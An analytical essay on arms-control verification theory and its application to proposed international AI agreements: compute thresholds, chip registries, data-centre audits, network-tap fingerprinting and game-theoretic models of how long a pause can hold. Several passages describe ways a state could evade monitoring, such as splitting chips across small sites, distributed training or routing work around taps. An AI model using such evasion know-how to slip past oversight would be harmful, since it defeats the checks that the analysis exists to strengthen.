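With invented values of p = 0.1, G = 40, C = 1 and S = 10, the watcher needs at least a 22% chance of detecting a failed effort. If a secret effort is twice as likely to succeed, the watcher needs about a 63% chance. Technologies that a state can develop quickly therefore need closer monitoring. The value of m is the level of openness that gives the watcher the required chance of detection.

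M depends on how tempted the inspecting state is to break the deal. The more its inspectors learn, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal.

The model predicts that states will sign without inspections where spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough. Elsewhere, they will sign with inspections if m is no greater than M, and otherwise they will not sign. Surprisingly, the model also implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting the weapon. But this assumes that enough access can make detection certain without too great a burden, which is reasonable for missile factories but doubtful for biology, where there are far more sites to check.

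The best evidence comes from the years between the world wars. In 1922 the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. The same governments could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because British officials did not want France, which was relying on Britain to defend it against Germany, to see how little they had, or what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

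Coe and Vaynman examine arms races in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, which makes them important cases, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

In a 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. They use two variables.

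Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop along different paths, how owners deploy them, and how fast one version can be converted into the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its cost. High integration lowers M. For example, an inspector checking a drone factory for armed models might also learn about unarmed military drones, the country's capacity to build more in wartime, and a company's secret battery design.

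Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies. Some changed over time and count more than once, which makes 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects. Long-range missiles since 1970 and early satellites; agreements in both episodes | Modest prospects, with few or restricted inspections. Warships, aircraft and tanks, among others; agreements in all 16 episodes, though in three the winners of a war imposed them |
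| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities. Nuclear and chemical weapons, among others; agreements in three of six episodes | A "dead zone". Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biology since 1953; one agreement in five episodes, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors |

They judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. This looks a little generous, because the authors judged the episodes themselves and counted motor vehicles as strong support, although hardly any government has wanted to limit them. By their own count, technologies that are widely used but easy to recognise also did better than "modest" suggests.

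Technologies that changed over time provide better evidence. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit needed no inspections because American intelligence could easily tell scientific satellites from weapons. Spacecraft became more versatile during the 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, and the United States refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the disclosures needed for inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

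### Five technologies on the two scales

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Yes. They sit in silos or on military vehicles, while space rockets use large, well-known launch sites | Narrowly, for nuclear strikes and space launches |
| Uranium enrichment plants | Not from outside. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, though inspectors inside can measure which | Narrowly, and at isolated sites that reveal little about other forces |
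| Vaccine factories | Hardly. The same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a dangerous quantity can be small | Narrowly in armed forces but widely in medicine and industry, where companies have valuable secrets |
| Malware | Hardly. Testers and attackers use similar code, and copies fit on any computer | Very widely. Showing an attack tool to inspectors can also ruin it, because the target can then repair the flaw |
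| AI data centres | The building is visible, but its work is not | Very widely. One site may serve shoppers, scientists and intelligence agencies |

Vaynman and Volpe put military AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". This is convincing for software inside a weapon, because an inspector would have to examine the code and might learn about other systems that use it. Large training sites are better prospects for inspection. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) treats them as harder to inspect than missile silos but easier than biotechnology, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power but may mix permitted and prohibited work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, and finds that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centres within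 a few years if they made a serious effort. Both may be right about different agreements, because counting chips requires much less access than learning what the chips are doing.

States might also make military systems easier to recognise. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would require military systems to have watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. But a state that wanted a secret advantage would have no reason to label its system, so the cartel would need a way to find unlabelled ones.

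### Seeing enough without seeing everything

Some methods reduce the access inspectors need to get the same assurance. Satellites and other remote sensors do this, as long as the agreement limits something they can see. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which ended in 1972, limited missile silos and submarines because satellites could count these more reliably than the missiles themselves.

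Other methods raise M by making access safer. Under managed access, inspectors see what they need and the host covers the rest, as with shrouded warheads under New START. Treaties can also limit visits to certain places and dates. A neutral inspectorate can help, but only if both sides trust it, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gave other governments a reason not to.

An information barrier is a device that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only a simple answer, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device. The host fears that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. From 1996 to 2002, specialists from the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices to measure plutonium from weapons, but no treaty has used them.

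The INF Treaty is a tested example of a less strict version. Inspectors permanently monitored a Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had identical first stages, and missiles left the factory in closed canisters. Opening each canister would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than Moscow would accept. American engineers therefore built CargoScan, an X-ray scanner at the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, without opening the canister. At missile bases, inspectors used a neutron detector, which could distinguish the missiles by their warheads and, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, caused little disruption.

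The methods worked well enough for both governments to carry out the treaty, destroying 2,692 missiles by 1991. The inspections continued until 2001. Still, according to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, Soviet officials complained that CargoScan's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

Better sensors can also make the trade-off worse. Daley points out that software good enough to detect a forbidden AI training run can be used to infer other things from the same data. Routine reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better tools. Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can check what information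 leaves the site and what the inspectors keep. He accepts that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government.

### Technology or political will?

Many sceptics think this attention to technology is misplaced. NIPP (2026), from an American defence institute, expresses doubt that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more mildly that both sides must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss enforcement.

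The INF Treaty partly supports Coe and Vaynman's theory. The American scanner helped, but the Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about inspection. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff told the Politburo that foreign inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions. The civilians outvoted him. Coe and Vaynman treat the leadership's change of mind as a new, more accurate judgement of the military risk, but a sceptic could just as well call it political will. If M is just whatever leaders believe they can safely show, it is hard to imagine a case that would refute the theory.

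The reason for SALT I's success is similarly unclear. A proposed freeze on missiles had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped to monitor compliance, but they stress that by the early 1970s Soviet missiles sat in silos and had become easy to distinguish from space rockets, a change they say had little to do with better satellites. The political explanation is that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States, while by 1972 it had caught up. All three changes probably helped, but we can't tell from one case which mattered most.

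Comparing negotiations between the same governments at the same time is more informative, because their general relationship cannot explain different outcomes. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, their second agreement on long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress. A difference in how hard the limits were to verify can explain this, though the two sides may also have wanted one agreement more than the other.

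Technology explains much less about why agreements end. Russian missile bases were about as easy to inspect in August 2022, when Moscow refused to resume New START inspections, as they had been in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three other treaties that states have abandoned, including the INF Treaty, and all three had worked with inspections or observation flights. Vaynman has since written a book on the political side, which argues, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

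Coe and Vaynman answer one version of the political objection, that hardliners at home block agreements. They say that if openness carried no risk, both sides could accept whatever inspections the most suspicious faction demanded. But this works only if that faction would accept a treaty with strict enough inspections, because politicians who oppose a treaty altogether can always ask for more. In early 1963, the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert.

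### Agreements with imperfect verification

The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether to allow three or seven inspections, but they still signed the partial test ban in 1963. They left out underground tests because these could look like earthquakes. The ban ended most radioactive fallout from testing, but both countries went on testing underground for decades. The 2015 deal with Iran made a similar compromise. It provided comprehensive monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but, as Coe and Vaynman point out, not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Monitoring those bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

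Imperfect monitoring is most useful when cheating takes a long time. If inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing a secret project in any one year, independent of other years, they have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of noticing a five-year project before it ends, but only a 30% chance of noticing a one-year project. They must also notice a project early enough for other governments to respond.

An AI agreement may leave much less time to catch a violation than agreements on battleships or bombs did. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development in which a rival starts six months behind the leader. If the rival secretly continues, it needs 12 months to catch up, or only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring the better-equipped rival takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The scenario is illustrative, and the monitoring estimate counts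 only the resources used, not the harm from any secrets that monitoring might expose.

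## Proposed AI agreements and how they would be verified

Governments have not begun to negotiate limits on frontier AI models, but researchers have drafted several possible agreements. Most would limit compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and inspectors can count chips. The limits are usually expressed in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in a whole training run. EU law already puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

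### Three designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold unless government testing bodies, called AI safety institutes, found an unacceptable risk. Earlier proposals put the threshold between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Under this treaty, the institutes would set it.

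The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its companion website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would stop nearly all progress in frontier AI.

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, let AI advance slowly under joint supervision, pause in 2035 and build superintelligence only in 2040.

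| | Conditional treaty | Annotated draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Models above a compute threshold, if auditors find an unacceptable risk | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of existing models above 10^23; research that improves models or AI chips | The pace of progress, with a ceiling that both countries raise together until the pause |
| Who joins | The United States and China at least | Any state; outsiders may not buy AI chips | The United States and China, then other countries with big AI programmes or a part in the chip supply chain |
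| Who checks | Safety institutes test models; private firms audit security and management | A new international agency | Each country regulates its own companies and inspects the other's data centres |
| What follows a breach | States must pause their own developers; no stated penalty for a state that refuses | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force | The deal ends, and each side can destroy data centres built under it |

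The conditional treaty is the least disruptive, but it depends on tests that can identify a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues call the science of these tests immature and quote Britain's institute as saying that the tests cannot certify a system as safe.

The annotated draft avoids this problem by banning large training runs regardless of test results. Its weak point is enforcement. It allows members to attack AI facilities even in countries that never joined. Members promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would not have made that promise.

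Its surprise inspections would also be harder to launch than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. At least eight of the 15 members of the agency's council would have to approve each one, while a chemical inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it. No country would have a veto, though. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but a government that has decided to build superintelligence is unlikely to give them up.

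Plan A tries to make a collapse of the deal less dangerous. Compute would keep growing during the deal, so a race that restarted afterwards would go faster than the original one. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two remedies, which are off switches that the rival controls and new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the data centres without starting a world war. Investors and Mongolians seem unlikely to welcome this.

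### Declaring compute

A declaration gives inspectors something to check. No international register of AI chips exists today, but outsiders can already estimate what a large site contains. Globaia's *The Build-out* explains how the research group Epoch AI finds likely sites from company announcements, building permits and requests for grid connections, then confirms construction with satellite images. Epoch AI estimates capacity from the size of the buildings, the cooling equipment, the electrical substations and any published chip counts. These methods would reveal that a declaration had left out a giant data centre, but not that it had left out a few thousand chips. Permits and company announcements are probably also less informative in China.

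The annotated draft would require every country to register, within 120 days, all clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with serial numbers where available, and to update the register every 90 days. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do at most 990 trillion operations a second, so a cluster just small enough to escape registration would reach the draft's main limit in

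10^24 / (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 63 million seconds

or two years. It would reach the lower limit, for further training of existing models, in 73 days. Real training runs seldom get more than half of a chip's top speed, so both times would at least double. Small unregistered clusters are therefore little threat to the first limit but could break the second within months.

### Counting chips

Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so new chips are the easiest part to control. Manufacturers keep sales records, and American export licences already cover many foreign buyers. But no count exists that both the United States and China can check. The annotated draft would put inspectors in the factories, require 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, and count broken chips as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed.

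Chips already sold are harder to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of them, mostly because they sit in enormous data centres. That estimate may be right, but it is the planners' own, and the US Commerce Department has been investigating a single suspected smuggler, Megaspeed, since 2024. Sales records for chips that Chinese factories made before inspectors arrived would belong to companies that the Chinese government could pressure.

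A country that owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s could hide 150,000 of them in the missing 1.5%. Running at 40% of top speed, these would pass the annotated draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under five hours. A treaty meant to keep everyone below that limit could not tolerate a hidden stock of this size, but Plan A can, because it aims to keep a secret project far behind the much larger open ones. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

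### Auditing data centres

Companies hire auditors to check the security of their data centres, but no foreign government has inspectors in them. Under Plan A, both countries would move their chips to licensed "whitesites", where the other side's auditors could confirm that monitoring equipment was installed and working. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the cost of the first equipment at a few billion dollars and later costs at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle than the risk that auditors might learn about military or commercial work at the site.

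The annotated draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections of undeclared sites per country per year, with access within 24 hours. A large data centre would be hard to hide even without these inspections, because 150,000 H100s and their cooling use roughly 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. But if the same chips were split among fifty 4-megawatt sites, each site would look like an ordinary factory or office computing centre.

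Such sites were once of little use for training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes work at Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold for training spread over distant sites. He points out that this undermines policies based on watching large data centres. The annotated draft would ban further research on distributed training, but the methods already published would remain available.

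### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector standing in a hall full of chips cannot see whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* propose much the same way to find out:

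1. The operator declares which programs the chips will run.
2. Devices called network taps, fitted to every cable into and out of the cluster, compute a hash of the data passing through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data.
3. The operator keeps the data, and the inspectors keep only the fingerprints.
4. Later the inspectors choose some records at random. The operator must send the matching data to a sealed facility with no outside connection, which repeats the declared computation and compares the results.

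Random checks work well against large-scale lying. If 1% of the records are false, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. But the method only tests data that passed through a tap, so a cheat would try to run an extra cable or keep the forbidden work entirely inside the cluster. Catching that would require power measurements and searches of the building.

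Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the design does not require either side to trust the other's chips. The design is still mostly a plan. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists basic open questions, such as whether the light signal in a cable needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether factories could make enough taps in time. *Fides*, which presents an open-source prototype of a tap, reports that the hardware firm Amodo graded the 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs and found four active and most of the others not started or behind. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that the technology could be ready in one to two years therefore assumes a much bigger effort than the present one.

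The delay is partly diplomatic. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* asks governments and companies which claims they most want to check, because some tools can test only one claim, such as whether a data centre is running a particular model that has passed its safety tests.

Some kinds of training would be hard to recognise even with good taps. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the best, and most of that work looks like serving customers. The annotated draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips until such training became impractical. Where inspectors still could not tell training from serving customers, the chips would have to be switched off.

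### Restricting research

The annotated draft would restrict research into more efficient training methods, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. Its agency would decide which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Governments classify some nuclear and cryptographic research, but no country generally forbids its scientists from looking for better ways to train AI.

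Inspectors would check this by interviewing researchers, tracking where the leading ones work and travel, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft cites an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. If so few people matter, monitoring them would be easier than inspecting thousands of biology laboratories, but the figure counts only those a company would trust with its money, and many more people could learn the work. AI models also do some of the research now, and inspectors cannot interview them in the same sense. Tracking scientists' movements would be a serious intrusion even in a free country.

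Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and would require AI companies to publish how they train their models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* gives the reason in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The drawback is that people working on a secret project could read the publications too.

In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic wanted penalties for spreading new methods, with Chinese and American officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Someone on the project's side replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if only the two governments knew a very efficient method, each could use it without the other's knowledge. Neither restricting the spread of methods nor allowing open discussion deals well with a discovery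 that needs only a few machines, since these can be hidden.

### Cheaper training and published models

Even without such a discovery, steady improvements in algorithms weaken any fixed compute limit. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After three years, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that once required 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. To keep capabilities where they were, the treaty would have to cut its limit to one twenty-seventh of the original. Some experts want a review every couple of months. The annotated draft lets the head of the agency lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

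Plan A would let AI advance mainly through more chips, which inspectors can count, while trying to slow improvements in algorithms. Its supporters accept that this would work only temporarily. Astral Codex Ten expects that ordinary university equipment will one day be enough to train a dangerous model, and that no agreement between states that distrust each other could then work, because anyone could hide a few computers.

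Model weights cannot be recalled once they are public. The annotated draft applies its lower limit of 10^23 FLOP to any further training of models whose weights are already public. This would stop a large company from openly turning an old model into a much stronger one, but it would do little to stop a criminal group with 16 chips and half a year. An agreement can at best prevent the publication of more dangerous weights, so it becomes less valuable with every strong open-weight model released before it takes effect.

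### Why time runs out during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan examines a problem that remains even when a pause has working inspections. If both countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres, a country that later breaks the pause in secret will have more compute and will catch up with the leader faster, even though the visible gap between them has not changed.

In a simplified version of Gan's model, the follower progresses each month by

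a + δG

where a is its own research speed, G is the gap to the leader, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader's work. If the leader stands still, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

In the main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, which makes δG/a about 3.9 and δ about 0.133. Compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year and has quadrupled by month 24. By then, δG/a has fallen to about 0.98 and the catch-up time to about 5.1 months. The full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 5.74 months. The catch-up time roughly halves rather than falling to a quarter because the follower does not learn from the leader any faster.

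This matters because the other country has to discover the breakout and respond before the follower catches up. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5 for each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. Suppose inspectors detect a breakout at an average rate of r per month. It then stays hidden through a response window of w months with probability e^(−rw), and a country keeps its promise if

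2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−rw)) + 3.2 × e^(−rw)

which simplifies to rw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27r, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so r can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest workable window is

0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed (r) | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs (racing = 1) |
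|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that both countries would do better to race. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. By then, the 36-month pause has less time left than a breakout needs, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. Racing becomes the better choice earlier, at month 14.8, if there is a one-month delay in responding, and later, at month 25.5, if both sides agree to do the same safety research.

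All these inputs are illustrative, and Gan says the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence. The model also leaves out the harm transparency can do to security. Including it would make monitoring less attractive and the dates earlier. Deterrence would still be weak protection, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

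The model assumes that the cheating country uses its whole national programme, so it underestimates the catch-up time under a treaty with accurate chip counts. If the country had only Plan A's hidden 1.5%, its own research would proceed at √0.015, or about 12%, of normal speed. The simplified formula then gives a catch-up time of about 26 months at the start and, if the hidden stock grew as fast as the rest, 16 or 17 months after two years. Plan A's five-year pause looks far too long for Gan's main example but less so for this one. Careful chip counting may therefore help a pause more than better detection of forbidden work on declared chips, though a pause needs both.

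### What governments want

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Within hours, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Trump, too, wanted joint rules. Trump's two statements are compatible if he would accept an agreement with China but not a global regulator.

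Trump's earlier remarks suggest that the bargain would be small. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that he wanted to leave American regulation of advanced AI unchanged and regarded the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Every design above requires the leading country to open up. Xi's position is easier to hold for a country that is behind, and he does not appear to have offered inspections of Chinese data centres. The incident channel the two governments have been discussing would not limit anything.

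United Nations bodies can inform an AI agreement but cannot impose one. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others. The United States objected to the panel. A separate group of scientific advisers to the Secretary-General prepared the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which suggests that a trusted verification system could be one of the most important ways to reduce the risks. It covers matters ranging from the size of a training run to the results of safety tests. In September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres again urged leaders to adopt guardrails.

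Some people outside government want to ban superintelligence. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for prohibiting it until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar demand into a plan for a coalition led by the United States and China. Today's AI applications would remain available under the plan. Another appeal, in September 2025, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, a deadline they will not meet.

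Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if such a plan happens.

### Would China cheat?

The most common objection is that China would sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. China's government controls its press and can punish insiders who talk. The annotated draft would offer whistleblowers asylum, but they would first have to get out of the country with their families.

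Plan A responds that its design assumes both sides will cheat as much as they can. Germ weapons can be made in an ordinary-looking laboratory, while a competitive AI project needs many chips. Plan A also argues that China has reasons to want the deal, because China shares the fear of losing control of AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from a forced tie.

This reply is strong if the monitoring works, but most of it does not exist yet. A treaty signed now would rely on satellites, sales records and spies. These can reveal where big data centres are, but not what the chips inside are doing. The objection is therefore a good argument against signing a strict limit now, but not against building and testing monitoring equipment. China would need the equipment too, since it has no more reason to trust American companies than the United States has to trust Chinese ones.

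Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. Gan's numbers partly support this, since a leader six months ahead could stop for up to 12 months without being overtaken, but it would then have no lead left.

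### Would a treaty freeze somebody's advantage?

Critics on each side fear that an agreement would put their country at a lasting disadvantage. American critics fear that the United States would lose its lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI could soon allow repression on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power. A Chinese official could object that a pause at today's levels would keep China permanently second, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps most states without nuclear weapons.

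Critics who say a treaty would favour the United States and critics who say it would favour China are objecting to different treaties. A simple pause favours the United States because it preserves the American lead. Plan A would let other countries catch up, which favours China, but it describes this as a benefit because a monopoly on powerful AI would be dangerous. To Americans, it argues that a lead is worth little if nobody can control what the leader builds. That argument will persuade only people who already think the danger is serious.

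Gan's model suggests that a very unequal bargain would also be fragile. If the leader expects 55% of control after an open race instead of 50%, and keeps that share when both cooperate, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from breaking the agreement. Cooperation then ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9, and at 60% it ends before month three. American negotiators who wanted a pause to last might therefore have to give up some of their country's advantage, for example by sharing the benefits of AI or letting China narrow the gap.

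Other countries would have less to bargain with. The annotated draft reserves five of its 15 council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Astral Codex Ten describes most governments under Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The offer could be generous if AI makes the world as rich as the plan expects. But these governments would have to trust the two powers to keep sharing for years after signing, and would have no vote to make them do so.
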